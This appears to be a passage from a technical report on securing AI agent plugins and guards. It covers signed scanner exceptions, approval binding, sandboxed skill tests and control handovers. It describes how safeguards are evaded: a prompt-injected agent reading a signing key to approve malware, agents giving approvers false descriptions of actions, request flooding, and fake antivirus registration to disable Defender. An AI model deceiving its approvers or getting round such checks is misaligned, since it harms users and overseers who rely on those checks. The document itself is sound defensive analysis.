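| Permitted behaviour | `src/parse.js` starts `bin/parse-helper` without a shell | Excludes other calls that start processes |
| Reason | The helper splits complicated commands; see ticket 482 | Lets somebody check the decision later |
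| Place | Developer laptops | Excludes build servers, which hold release passwords |
| Signer | Security team, key 7 | Identifies who accepted the risk |
| Dates | Issued 7 December 2026, expires 7 March 2027 | Forces a new decision after 90 days |

The signature has to cover every field, or somebody could keep the signature and change the expiry date. The hash has to cover the helper and a list of the exact library versions and their hashes, because the installer may download libraries separately. The exception also has to include the rule's version number. Otherwise, if the scanner's developers broadened the rule, the exception would start to cover findings that nobody had reviewed.

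### Verifying the exception

When somebody installs the guard, the installer and scanner go through these steps:

1. The installer puts the plugin's files in a temporary folder and computes their hash.
2. The scanner applies all its rules to that copy. If no finding requires a block, the installation continues without an exception.
3. For each blocking finding, the scanner looks for a record with the same hash, rule and rule version.
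4. It verifies the record's signature before relying on the record's other fields.
5. It confirms that the signer may grant exceptions to this rule and that nobody has revoked the key.
6. It checks the expiry date and the machine.
7. It compares the finding with the permitted behaviour.
8. If every blocking finding has a valid record, the installer installs the copy in the temporary folder and logs the exceptions it used. Otherwise, it blocks the plugin.

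The installer must not download the plugin again in the last step, because an attacker who controlled the server could send different files the second time. In step 7, a static scanner can check which file contains the call and which program the call names, but it can't check everything that program will do. An OpenClaw operator could put most of these checks in an install policy.

If the guard's author publishes version 1.0.1, the new version's hash won't match the record, so the scanner blocks the update and the laptops keep version 1.0.0. This delay is harmful if the update fixes a security hole. But the reviewer has already read version 1.0.0 and can concentrate on the changes.

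Suppose version 1.0.1 also reads cloud passwords, which triggers a second rule. Even if a careless reviewer renews the process-starting exception for the new hash, that exception doesn't cover the second finding, so the scanner still blocks the plugin.

After the exception expires on 7 March, the scanner blocks new installations of the guard. It is probably better to keep existing copies running and warn the security team, unless somebody has found a problem with the guard. Disabling those copies would remove a working protection because somebody had missed a deadline, which would itself be a control conflict.

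The reason for revoking a signer's key affects whether the team can still trust the exceptions it signed. If the signer has left the company, the team can stop the key from signing new exceptions and keep the old ones valid. If somebody has stolen the key, every exception it signed is suspect, including those for plugins already on the laptops. A thief can backdate a forged exception, so the team needs an independent log of when the signer issued each one. The laptops also need a current list of revoked keys, since a laptop that refreshes its list daily could accept a stolen key for up to 24 hours after the revocation.

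### What existing designs sign

DefenseClaw lets an operator allow a named plugin to make a call that DefenseClaw's scanner would otherwise flag. Cisco's sample entry allows `@internal/power-user-kit` to use `child_process.exec`. According to a comment, such entries are rare and require a signed manifest, the file that declares a plugin's name, permissions and dependencies. The signature is therefore on the plugin's manifest rather than on the exception, which is an ordinary line in the operator's settings.

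The sample entry has no hash, reason or expiry date, so the permission appears to cover the plugin's next release too, as long as that release has a signed manifest. This is reasonable if the company wrote the plugin itself, as the name suggests it did, but riskier for a third-party guard, because anyone who stole the publisher's signing key could produce a release that inherited the permission.

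The exemption file in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of tools for controlling agents, comes closest to the example guard's record. According to Microsoft's *Security Scanning for Plugin Contributors*, an exemption can cover a line, a rule, a known vulnerability or a category of findings in one file. Every exemption must give a reason, and those for critical or high-severity findings also need an approver and a ticket. The scanner treats a finding as active again once a temporary exemption expires, but a permanent exemption needs no expiry date.

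The approver's name is plain text in a file that comes with the plugin, so a contributor can type any name. One of the sample entries gives the approver as "my-alias". The safeguard depends on somebody reading the file before accepting the contribution. The exemption also doesn't contain a hash of the code, so one that covers a whole category of findings in a file can still apply after the file changes.

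Microsoft's toolkit does use signatures at installation, where it rejects any plugin without a valid signature from a trusted author. A developer can turn this check off with `verify=False`, which Microsoft warns against using in production. To prevent that, the guide suggests the setting `verify=not os.getenv("AGT_PRODUCTION", False)`, but this does the reverse. On a production machine where `AGT_PRODUCTION` has a value such as "true", `not` turns that value into false and switches verification off. On a developer's machine without the variable, verification stays on. Anyone who copied the line could therefore install unsigned plugins in production.

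QGIS, a free mapping program, lets plugin developers make many of the exceptions to its security scanner's rules themselves. Some developers have a good case for an exception. Jakimow (2026), in *Existing plugin versions should not be marked with "security issues"*, describes plugins that let scientists run their own Python code on their data. These plugins need Python's `exec` function, which the scanner has a rule against. QGIS's *Security Scanning* gives developers three options for a false positive: skip the rule, add a settings file to the plugin or ask the administrators for a review.

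QGIS's *Rule Configuration & Skipping* explains that when a developer skips a rule, the skip applies to only one version of the plugin, and administrators can see it. By default, developers can't skip critical rules. But an older upload interface can't accept a list of rules to skip, so the server skips every skippable rule for plugins uploaded through it, even though the developer never requested this.

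Settings files can suppress findings even from rules that developers can't skip. QGIS's *Security Config Files* states that critical issues still block a plugin, but also that the files determine which findings the scanning tools report. A critical finding that a file suppresses therefore wouldn't cause a block. QGIS labels plugin versions that use these files "Validated (configured)" so that administrators can find them, and it may restrict the files later. In *How do I get rid of the security warning on my plugin?*, Stevenson (2026) suggests the even simpler method of adding the comment `# nosec` to the end of the flagged line.

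These options suit the aim stated in QGIS's *Plugin Repository Security Enhancements* (2026), which is to ensure that developers have considered each finding and "either consciously chosen to ignore it, or fixed it". They help honest developers avoid mistakes but are much less useful against a malicious developer, who can deliberately ignore a finding.

| Design | What the exception specifies | When it ends | What has a signature |
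|---|---|---|---|
| DefenseClaw | Plugin and permitted call | No date in the sample | The plugin's manifest |
| Microsoft's toolkit | Finding, reason and, for serious findings, approver and ticket | On a date, if temporary | The plugin, at installation |
| QGIS's skipped rules | Plugin version and rule | With that version | Nothing in the exception |

None of these designs includes a signature on the exception itself. NVIDIA comes closer in its process for releasing skills. Developers fix each high-risk finding or record why they accept it, then sign the skill's folder. The release checklist calls for signing the exact folder that passed review, and *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the signature covers the folder's scripts and supporting files as well as its instructions. If the folder includes the reasons for accepting findings, the signature binds those reasons to the code. However,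 the publisher signs the folder, and a company may want its own security team to decide which findings to accept.

ClawHub had also planned to sign skills as the final step in its checks, but according to Koc and colleagues, this step didn't yet exist at the end of May 2026. When OpenClaw announced its work with NVIDIA, it introduced *Skill Cards*, which summarise a skill's publisher, abilities, origin and scan results, but it didn't mention signing. ClawHub doesn't appear to have announced skill signing since then, so it probably hadn't introduced it by early December 2026.

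Users can get separate signing tools from ClawHub, but ClawHub has flagged some of them. One tool signs skills with real keys and keeps a list of trusted authors, and ClawHub flagged it for review. ClawHub also flagged Signet as suspicious. Users may therefore have to dismiss a warning about a signing tool before they can use it to verify other skills.

### Attestations, VEX and emergency access

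A software *attestation* is a signed statement about an artifact. One common kind, a *provenance attestation*, records where a package came from, such as its source repository and the automated workflow that built it. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how npm, PyPI and other registries use them. A signed exception could use the same structure to record that a named party allows specific files to break a particular rule. PyPI's standard allows attestations to be added after a file is uploaded. Exceptions would need this too, because a company usually reviews a plugin after its author has published it.

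Package registries also show why a signed statement should not rely on names. npm lets a project publish through an approved repository, but the settings identified that repository by name instead of permanent ID. According to Nesbitt, npm tightened its rules after a report revealed this. An exception for any plugin called "example-guard" would have a similar weakness, because the name can stay the same while the code or owner changes.

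VEX, short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, is a format for stating whether a known vulnerability affects a product. For example, a supplier can declare that its product includes a faulty library but never runs the faulty part, so a scanner can dismiss the alarm. One of Microsoft's sample exemptions, though not in VEX format, similarly allows a vulnerable version of a networking library because the plugin makes only internal calls and doesn't use the affected feature.

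VEX wouldn't solve the example guard's problem, because starting a helper process isn't a known vulnerability with a catalogue number. A VEX statement is also a factual claim that each user can accept or reject, while an exception grants permission. A company could use a supplier's VEX statement as evidence when deciding whether to issue an exception.

*Emergency access*, also called break-glass access, lets somebody act before getting the usual approval, with a review afterwards. Some hospital systems, for example, let a doctor open a normally restricted record by giving a reason, and staff check the log later. In Workloft's simple version, a changed skill normally waits 14 days before the company trusts it again, but somebody can end the wait early by writing down a reason.

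Emergency access could help if a patch for the example guard came out on a Saturday night while attackers were exploiting the flaw. The engineer on duty could sign an exception for that exact release, valid for 48 hours, and the system could alert the security team. On Monday, a reviewer would either issue a normal exception or remove the release. The review can't undo a theft, and a malicious plugin needs only seconds to copy passwords. Emergency access therefore makes sense only when waiting is clearly more dangerous than installing unreviewed code. The team should also count how often people use it, because if most updates become emergencies, the normal process is too slow.

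### Binding an approval to an exact action

An approval can fail if the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* (October 2026) that an approval protects an action only if it covers exactly that action and a compromised agent can't produce the approval.

An audit of ten systems for building or running agents found that something could change the action after approval in four of the eight systems where this could be measured. Based on a reading of the systems' interfaces, the audit also concluded that none produces an approval record that an outsider can verify. OpenClaw ties its "allow always" permissions to the parsed command and working folder, which is fairly precise, but it doesn't sign them.

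The researchers then built their own system, ASU, to test a stricter design:

1. The agent sends a proposed action to a *gateway*, a separate program that the agent can't control.
2. The gateway stores a standard description of the action, including every detail that affects the result, and computes its hash.
3. It shows the user a card based on that description.
4. If the user approves, the user's phone signs a message containing the hash and a number that is valid only once.
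5. The gateway verifies the signature and carries out the stored action once. If the agent has submitted a changed version, the gateway refuses it.

Simulated attackers who changed or reused an action after approval succeeded every time when the approval wasn't bound to the action, but never against ASU. Microsoft's toolkit has a similar design for agent actions, separate from its plugin exemptions, and it also rejected actions that had changed. The eight steps for verifying an exception apply the same principle by requiring the installer to use the copy that the scanner examined.

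Binding doesn't help if the user approves the wrong action. In one set of tests, the agent gave a false description of what it was about to do. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw only that description, and 3% of the time when the approver compared ASU's card with the original task. The card also included the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted, and attacks still succeeded 54% of the time with simulated approvers who believed that explanation.

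Kodathala and colleagues also had 15 language models act as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text instead of real content.

Binding also doesn't solve the problem of too many prompts. ASU allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Even with limits like these, an agent that flooded the user with requests got a harmful one approved between 45% and 60% of the time. Without the limits, it always succeeded. Microsoft's design accepted 50 pending requests and left it to the surrounding program to set any limit.

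The flooding tests used simulated people, and the researchers chose how often those people made mistakes. The percentages therefore don't predict what real users would do. Whatever the exact figures, a signature that covers every detail of an action gives little protection if a tired person signs a harmful one.

### A valid signature on harmful code

A signature shows that somebody with the key approved certain files, not that the files are safe. In December 2024, attackers compromised the Python package Ultralytics. Nesbitt notes that the first malicious releases had valid attestations because they came from the project's real build workflow. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen registry password, and those releases had no attestations. Investigators could use this difference to tell the two attacks apart.

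A signed exception limits what a mistaken approval permits. It also gives the company a record of who made the mistake and why, when investigators might otherwise have only a flag in an old script.

The signature doesn't prove that the signer saw the right code. Kodathala and colleagues used formal proofs to separate the claim that the user's key signed a particular action under ASU from the claim that the user saw that action and agreed to it. The second claim holds only if the page displays the real action and the user bases their decision on it. Similarly, somebody could show a signer one version of the example guard while the signing tool receives the hash of another. A signer can reduce this risk by downloading the reviewed files independently and computing the hash on a separate machine.

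A hash also can't cover code that doesn't exist yet. A hash of dcg-guard's installer, for example, would cover the installer's text but not the script it downloads from GitHub. A reviewer should refuse an exception for an installer like that until its author includes the script in the package or makes the installer verify the script's hash.

### Stolen keys

Anyone who steals a signer's private key can issue exceptions for malware until the company notices. The company can limit the damage by restricting each key to a few rules and letting nobody exempt confirmed malware. It can also require two signatures for the most serious findings, or keep the key on a hardware device that signs records without revealing the key.

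Some registries have replaced long-lived publishing passwords with short-lived credentials that they issue to a project's build workflow. This leaves less to steal, but Nesbitt points out that an attacker who compromises the workflow can publish malicious releases through it. Signing exceptions automatically would have the same weakness and would also remove the human decision that the signature is supposed to record.

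If an agent runs on the user's own machine and the private key is an ordinary file in the user's home folder, an agent with shell access can read the key. A prompt injection could then lead the agent to sign an exception for a malicious plugin. A key on a phone or hardware device avoids this if each signature requires the user's approval there. In the tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a phone stopped no more attacks than a trusted display on the agent's machine did, but none of those tests compromised the display.

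### Careless reviewers and growing lists

Reviewers can approve exceptions by rote, just as users can approve permission prompts, but central review reduces the number of decisions. If 300 employees use the example guard and its author releases 26 updates a year, they must make 7,800 decisions with an override flag. With signed exceptions, a reviewer makes 26. Spending an hour on each review would take 26 hours a year, compared with 130 hours for the overrides at one minute each.

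However, a careless reviewer now makes the same mistake for all 300 employees. Kodathala and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they let simulated users grant a standing permission for similar actions. This cut the success rate of one attack from 20% to zero for a fairly attentive user, but raised it from 30% to 70% for a user who sometimes approved without reading, because one bad decision also covered later actions. Central review is therefore worth having only if the reviewers examine the code. A company can test them with planted plugins, as it can test employees who use override flags.

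The number of exceptions can also grow quickly. If a company uses 40 plugins, each with 26 releases a year and two false findings per release, its reviewers have to issue 2,080 exception records a year. They may soon prefer an exception that covers all future releases, like the one in DefenseClaw's sample. Microsoft reviews exemptions every quarter and again before moving a plugin to its curated marketplace, which should catch some that are no longer needed. Expiry dates help too, but reviewers can start renewing exceptions out of habit.

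Old exceptions are easier to forget if the scanner hides the findings they cover, as JFrog's ignore rules do. Continuing to show each finding with its exception next to it would be better. Exception records can also reveal a bad rule. If 30 of the 40 plugins need an exception to the process-starting rule, improving the rule would probably save more work than issuing exceptions faster. QGIS has acknowledged that some of its rules cause such problems and invites developers to report them.

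### Developers without a signer

Many guards come from one person with no security team, and many users run an agent alone. The guard's author could sign an exception for it, but so could a malicious guard's author. A registry would be a more independent signer, but it would need enough reviewers to examine thousands of plugins. ClawHub hasn't yet announced even ordinary signatures for skills.

Small projects may also find signing too complicated. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, a framework for securing software builds. The study identified complex implementation and unclear communication as the main obstacles to adoption. RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, has an older signing system that is rarely used, according to its own guide. The RubyGems installer checks those signatures only when the user requests it. Signed exceptions would probably be rarely used too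 if users had to set up the checks themselves.

A person working alone can get much of the benefit without a signature. Workloft's hash check is a small script, and the same approach could let an installer accept only releases that the user has reviewed. The list of approved hashes would have to be stored where the agent can't edit it. A signature is more valuable when other people rely on the decision, because it lets them verify who made it without trusting every machine that stores the list.

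## Designing controls that do not block each other

A company that issues thousands of exceptions a year probably hasn't fixed the cause of its false blocks. Scanners would block fewer guards if they had better evidence about each plugin, if controls could coordinate, and if developers fixed bad rules before users got used to overriding them. Companies already use most of the designs below, though rarely to prevent control conflicts.

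| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability declarations | The author's list of what a plugin does, and its code | Any mismatches | Authors have to write accurate lists | Measured on skills, not guards |
| Project context | The plugin and the project it comes from | A judgement of whether flagged code fits the project | Reading a whole project per plugin | Tested on skills, not guards |
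| Sandboxed test runs | The plugin, test tasks and decoy files | A record of what the plugin did | Up to minutes per plugin | Tested on skills, not guards |
| Registration | A guard's identity and status | One control in charge of each job | Vetting the guards | In use for Windows antivirus, untested for agents |
| Outside guards | The agent's traffic or commands | Permission or refusal | Extra setup and less context | In use, effect on conflicts unmeasured |
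| Trusted publishers | A publisher's identity and history | Lighter checks | Vetting, and exposure to stolen accounts | In limited use, effect unmeasured |
| Compatibility tests | Legitimate guards and a new scanner release | A list of false blocks | Keeping the collection current | Similar tests exist for Windows and for code checkers |
| Override monitoring | Records of blocks and overrides | A list of rules to repair | Logging and manual review | In use for code checkers, untested for install scanners |

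### Comparing declarations with behaviour

A *capability declaration* is an author's list of what a plugin needs to do. The example guard's list would include starting `bin/parse-helper`, reading one settings file and contacting one server. A scanner could compare the list with the code and accept the call to the helper without needing an exception. If a later version also read cloud passwords, the scanner would find a mismatch and block that version.

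Few skill authors currently declare the tools their skills use. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp. Only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those declarations left out something the skill could do. Among ClawHub declarations, 88% did. The skill format also has no checkable way to declare access to passwords. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model inferred what each skill could do, using a scanner from the company where three of the five researchers work.

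Authors have little reason to be accurate, because the declaration restricts nothing and only lists tools that the agent may use without asking. Enforcement would change this. In Samuel, a small project with its own plugin system, the host program refuses any action that a plugin didn't declare, and an update that adds capabilities triggers a new prompt. But enforcement also gives authors a reason to declare too much, as researchers have usually found with phone apps.

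An attacker could also declare everything truthfully. A guard can legitimately read every command and contact a server, so a fake guard could declare the same behavior and produce no mismatch. Declarations are therefore more useful for catching a recipe finder that requests access to passwords, or an update that does more than the previous version.

Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor, instead of the plugin's author, could determine its capabilities and sign the result for that version. They haven't built or tested this.

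### Reading the surrounding project

A scanner can also examine the project a plugin comes from. The example guard's project might contain a test for each dangerous command, which would help show that the commands are there for comparison. When Holzbauer and colleagues tried this with skills, nearly all the flags they rechecked disappeared.

To use a plugin's surrounding project as context, a scanner has to download and read far more text than the plugin itself, and some plugins have no public project. Attackers can exploit this method by copying a legitimate project around a malicious plugin or by adding malicious code to a real one. A scanner should therefore use the project to interpret a finding, but not to excuse a plugin that sends passwords to an unknown recipient.

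### Test runs in a sandbox

A test run can show what a plugin actually does. DefenseClaw offers an optional one, in which Cisco's scanner loads the plugin in a sandbox, records its web requests and fails it if it contacts an undeclared address. The sample settings allow five seconds for the run. The example guard would probably pass, but passing would show little because the guard does nothing until the agent tries to run a command.

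Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, describe a more thorough test for skills, which works like a controlled experiment:

1. A language model infers from the skill's description what the skill should need to do, then looks for code that might go further.
2. SkillSentry creates two imitation environments. They are identical except that one contains a decoy, such as a fake password file, to which the suspicious code might react.
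3. An agent performs the same task in each environment, once with the skill and once without it.
4. SkillSentry ignores anything that also happened without the skill. It reports a violation only if the remaining action succeeded, came from the skill's code and went beyond the advertised purpose.

One skill was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and gave no confirmation, and the files disappeared only when the skill was on. Another scanner, Skill Vetter, had accepted the description. SkillSentry classified the skill as malicious, which seems harsh for a script that clears its own temporary folders, but the skill did delete files without confirmation.

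On one set of test skills, SkillSentry wrongly flagged 4.2% of the harmless ones, while seven configurations of other scanners flagged between 28% and 54%. SkillSentry still caught 96% of the harmful skills. Its advantage nearly disappeared on a second set, where it wrongly flagged 2.3% and caught 95%, while Skill Vetter running in OpenClaw wrongly flagged 3.9% and caught 99%.

Even a 2.3% false positive rate would be too high for automatic blocking, because SkillSentry would flag about 232 harmless plugins and 28 malicious ones in the hypothetical registry of 10,000.

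The test is also slow, taking about two minutes per skill, and it uses about 20 times as much language-model input as Cisco's scanner does with its model enabled. One machine would need about 93 days to test the 67,453 skills in the ClawHub dataset, although a registry could divide the work among many machines.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) warns that a clean run in its sandbox tests doesn't prove a skill is harmless. Pandey and colleagues inferred that half the skills in their study could run shell commands, but only about one in 12 did so during a single sandbox session. Some skills also included a setup script that changed the agent's saved configuration, but the sandbox never ran it because none of the skill's other files mentioned it. A test could miss the setup helper in blasrodri's ClawGuard for the same reason.

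Attackers can exploit this by making malicious behaviour depend on conditions that the test doesn't reproduce. SkillSentry searches the code to identify those conditions, then tries to supply them with decoys. Without that search, it caught only 8% of harmful skills in one set and 4% in the other, though the round percentages in this part of the study suggest small samples. When Li and colleagues' system can't trigger the suspicious behaviour, it returns "unresolved" instead of a pass. An installer then has to choose between failing open and failing closed.

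A fair test of a guard has to include dangerous commands for the guard to block. Nobody appears to have run such tests on a collection of legitimate guards.

### How Windows antivirus products take turns

Two antivirus products on one computer can slow it down or interfere with each other. Windows has a long-established way of avoiding this, which text/plain's *The Windows Security App* (2026), a post by a Microsoft employee who works on Defender, explains:

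1. When another company's antivirus product installs itself, it registers with the Windows Security Center, which keeps track of the computer's protections.
2. Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, steps back.
3. After every restart, the other product has a short time to register again.
4. If it doesn't, or if it reports that it isn't working properly, Defender resumes.

The post says Defender enters *passive mode* when another antivirus product takes over, but according to Microsoft, Defender usually turns off completely on a home computer. Passive mode is mostly for computers that a company has enrolled in Microsoft's paid service, Defender for Endpoint. In this mode, Defender still receives updates and can scan files, but the other product handles real-time blocking.

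Defender's automatic handover to another antivirus product depends on the Security Center service. If somebody turns that service off, Defender can't detect the other product, and both try to protect the computer at once. Windows Server doesn't have the automatic handover, so an administrator has to put Defender into passive mode or disable it.

Companies that want to keep two security products active can configure each one to ignore the other's files. Microsoft's *Considerations with concurrent security solutions* recommends this but acknowledges that neither product then checks the other for tampering.

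The handover also gives attackers a way to turn Defender off. In January 2026, TechRepublic's *Hackers Disable Windows Security With New Malware Attack* reported on a campaign that disabled Windows protections without exploiting a software vulnerability. Windows Report's *Hackers Trick Windows Into Turning Off Its Own Security Protections* explains that the malware registered a fake antivirus product, and Defender shut down as it would for a real one.

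Microsoft's existing restrictions on who could register evidently weren't enough. Only members of its antivirus programme may use the registration interface, and Broadcom's *Endpoint Protection No Longer Disables Windows Defender On Some Windows 10 Computers* notes that since Windows 10 version 1903, products have had to register through a specially protected process.

### What an agent platform would need

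An agent platform could copy the Windows arrangement, starting with a register of guards. Each guard would list the actions it checks and report whether it is working. OpenClaw has a small part of such a register. Its *Manifest capability fields* describes a section of the manifest where a plugin can list the tool policies it supplies, which OpenClaw can read without running the plugin. A full register would also let an install scanner identify a plugin as a guard, which can be expected to contain attack patterns.

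The platform would need an order of precedence for controls that compete for the same position. Two guards can often run side by side, since any block is final in OpenClaw. But DefenseClaw's proxy and an operator's own proxy, for example, both handle outgoing traffic, and a rule about which one receives it first could prevent a collision between them.

Verified identity matters because a fake guard could otherwise register to switch off a real one. It is difficult to decide who should do the verifying. To join Microsoft's antivirus programme, a company has to sell or distribute a finished product, sign its code, accept a confidentiality agreement and pass an independent test every year. The example guard's author, who works alone, would have little chance of qualifying.

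The platform's owner may also have its own guard to promote. *In Wake of Kaspersky Suit, Microsoft Explains Windows 10 Security Approach* (Mackie, 2017) reported that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had filed antitrust complaints against Microsoft in 2017. Two months later, Microsoft announced changes to how it treats other antivirus products and said it had found common ground with Kaspersky. An agent platform could partly avoid this conflict of interest by letting the operator of each machine approve guards for it, although a careless operator could then approve a fake one.

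Finally, no control should retire until its replacement works. If the example guard were taking over from a platform's built-in command checker, the handover could go like this:

1. The guard registers for shell commands, and the platform verifies that the operator has approved this exact version.
2. The platform gives the guard one command that it should block and one that it should allow, without running either.
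3. If the guard answers both correctly, the built-in checker steps back.
4. The platform repeats the test every minute with different commands. If the guard fails, the built-in checker resumes.

A broken guard would then leave commands unchecked for about a minute at most. This is safer than relying on the guard's own health report, though a malicious guard might detect the tests and work correctly only during them. No agent platform appears to have built or tested the whole arrangement.

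### Guards outside the agent

A guard that runs outside the agent program doesn't have to pass the plugin scanner, and a compromised agent has a harder time turning it off. OpenClaw is moving some of its network protection outside because a web address the agent has checked can lead somewhere different by the time the agent connects. Its Proxyline component sends traffic to a separate proxy, which can check the destination as it connects.

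The proxy has less context than a plugin would. It can detect where a request is going but not whether the user asked for it. OpenClaw also acknowledges that some traffic can bypass Proxyline, including traffic from other programs that the agent starts, and an attacker would look for one of these routes.

A version of the example guard that runs outside the agent would have to control the program that runs shell commands. If the agent only consulted the guard, a compromised agent could run commands without consulting it. Moving the guard outside keeps a plugin scanner from refusing it, but a firewall or sandbox might still block it.

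### Trusted publishers

A registry can reduce false blocks by checking established publishers less strictly. OpenClaw does this to a limited extent by letting its official ClawHub packages skip the release check that applies to community packages. It has also said it is exploring tiers for trusted publishers and for packages that pass a stricter review.

An attacker who takes over a trusted account inherits its privileges and often many users. Valid signatures don't prevent this, as the malicious Ultralytics releases showed. If a scanner ignores findings about starting processes when the publisher is trusted, an attacker who steals the account of the example guard's author could replace the helper with malware without triggering a block.

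A safer design would let a publisher's status affect only findings that somebody has already reviewed. The scanner could accept the unchanged helper in the next release but apply every rule to new code. No published test appears to show how many false blocks this would prevent.

### Testing scanners on legitimate guards

Scanner developers could keep a set of guards that reviewers have confirmed as legitimate, and test every new scanner release on it before shipping it. If the old release passed 48 of 50 guards and the new one passes 41, the developers know that a rule change has caused seven more false blocks.

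Microsoft and Google have both described fixing problems before a rollout. In *Evolving our Windows approach to AV, thanks to partner feedback* (2017), Microsoft promised to work through compatibility problems with each antivirus company before offering a major Windows update to that company's customers. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* says that Google runs each new compiler check on its whole codebase and fixes the existing problems before the check can stop anyone's work.

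The collection should also contain malicious imitations of guards, such as c-goro's SkillGuard, because a scanner that passed everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It doesn't have to be very large. If a new rule wrongly blocked 5% of legitimate guards, a random sample of 50 would include at least one blocked guard about 92% of the time. But the collection would gradually become outdated, and if it were public, attackers could study it and imitate its guards. Nobody seems to have published compatibility results for guards and install scanners.

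### Google's limits on false alarms

Google's published rules for its static analysis tools, which look for mistakes in code, call a finding an *effective false positive* if the developer takes no useful action after seeing it. This includes correct findings that nobody understands, but not wrong ones that lead a developer to improve the code.

How many of these Google tolerates depends on how much a finding disrupts people's work:

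- A check that stops code from compiling must produce no effective false positives.
- A check that comments during code review, when a colleague examines a proposed change, must keep them below 10%.

Google avoids compiler warnings that don't stop the build, because its developers ignored them.

In Google's code review, each finding has a "Please fix" button and a "Not useful" button, which sends a report to the team that maintains the check. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks rises above 10%, Google can disable the check until its authors improve it. Google puts the overall rate of effective false positives at just under 5%.

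These rules followed some failures. In 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from the Java checker FindBugs, but they fixed the code in only 16% of cases. Google also once let individual developers hide findings they disliked. When it removed this option, many developers complained, which revealed bugs in the tools that the tools' developers hadn't known about because people had been hiding the findings. For instance, one C++ checker had been running on files in a different language.

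An install scanner couldn't simply adopt the 10% limit. To meet it on the imaginary registry, a scanner that caught 27 of the 30 malicious plugins could flag only three of the 9,970 harmless ones. Google's checks mostly look for honest mistakes, which are far more common than malware and aren't deliberately hidden. The principle that blocking requires stronger evidence than commenting still applies. A scanner could block only on findings that are almost never wrong and send the rest to a reviewer.

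### Tracking overrides for each rule

An override rate for the whole scanner can hide one very bad rule among many good ones, so it is better to calculate one for each rule. Amazon does something similar for code checks. *Long-term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives* explains that if developers often ignore a rule's findings, either the rule raises many false alarms or nobody can act on what it reports.

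Security rules need an additional check, because a rule that users nearly always override may still catch the rare real attack. Suppose the process-starting rule blocks 500 installations and users override 480 of them. A reviewer examines a random 50 of the overrides and finds that all were false alarms. With a sample that small, up to about 6% of the overrides could still have been mistakes, which would be about 29 dangerous installations. The developers should therefore try narrowing the rule before deleting it, for example by no longer matching the JavaScript method that shares the name `exec`.

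An attacker could also try to get a useful rule retired by publishing harmless plugins that trigger it, then using many accounts to override the blocks. This would be easier on a public registry than inside a company, where each override can be traced to a known employee. A registry should give little weight to overrides from new accounts and never retire a rule automatically.

OpenClaw applies similar thinking to its own source code, which it scans with 148 rules that check whether past security bugs have returned. It argues that a noisy rule is worse than none because it "teaches the team to ignore the channel". That may be too strict when a noisy rule is the only protection against a serious attack. Such a rule could send its findings to a reviewer instead of blocking users.

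### What a user sees at the block

Better evidence and rules won't remove every false block, so the message that explains a block still matters. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a scanner for companies that use Claude. It examines third-party skills and plugins when somebody uploads or edits them. A scan usually takes one or two minutes and gives one of three results.

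| Result | Meaning | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The scan found no sign of malicious behaviour | Use the plugin, with no extra message |
| Warn | The scan couldn't fully verify the plugin | Acknowledge a caution banner and continue |
| Fail | The scan detected malicious content | Nothing, unless somebody with the right permission allows the plugin |

A person with that permission can choose "Allow anyway", though Anthropic is introducing the option gradually and some companies may not have it yet. The choice covers only one version of the plugin, and the person can revoke it later. This is much narrower than OpenClaw's old flag, but broader than a signed exception in one respect, because it accepts the whole plugin instead of one finding. It also removes the banner for everyone with access, so colleagues who install the plugin later don't see that the scanner flagged it.

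Anthropic advises users who suspect a mistake to edit the plugin and upload it again. Developers of legitimate guards might therefore have to remove useful attack patterns to satisfy the scanner. This advice could also help attackers, who can keep changing a malicious plugin until it passes. The scanner doesn't cover plugins that a company already had when it turned scanning on. There appear to be no published figures on the scanner's accuracy.

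A block message should explain the finding and offer a narrow remedy before it mentions any general override. For the example guard, it might read:

```
Blocked: example-guard 1.0.0
Reason:  src/parse.js starts another program, bin/parse-helper
Rule:    starts-process
To ask your security team to allow this version to break this rule:
  scanner request-exception example-guard@1.0.0 --rule starts-process
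```

If the message suggests a general override flag, people will copy it into guides and scripts, where it will keep working for other plugins. If they copy the command above instead, it only requests a review of one version. The same is true if an agent reads the message and runs the command, as long as the agent can't approve its own request.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a message like this reduces the use of broad overrides. The closest evidence is from Google, where developers complained about once a week that one code checker had miscounted. The checker was right each time, but its message didn't explain that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. Google added that explanation, and the complaints stopped. Clearer wording may therefore prevent some overrides of correct blocks. But a user who has been wrongly blocked also needs someone to answer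 their request quickly, or they will be tempted to use the general flag again.
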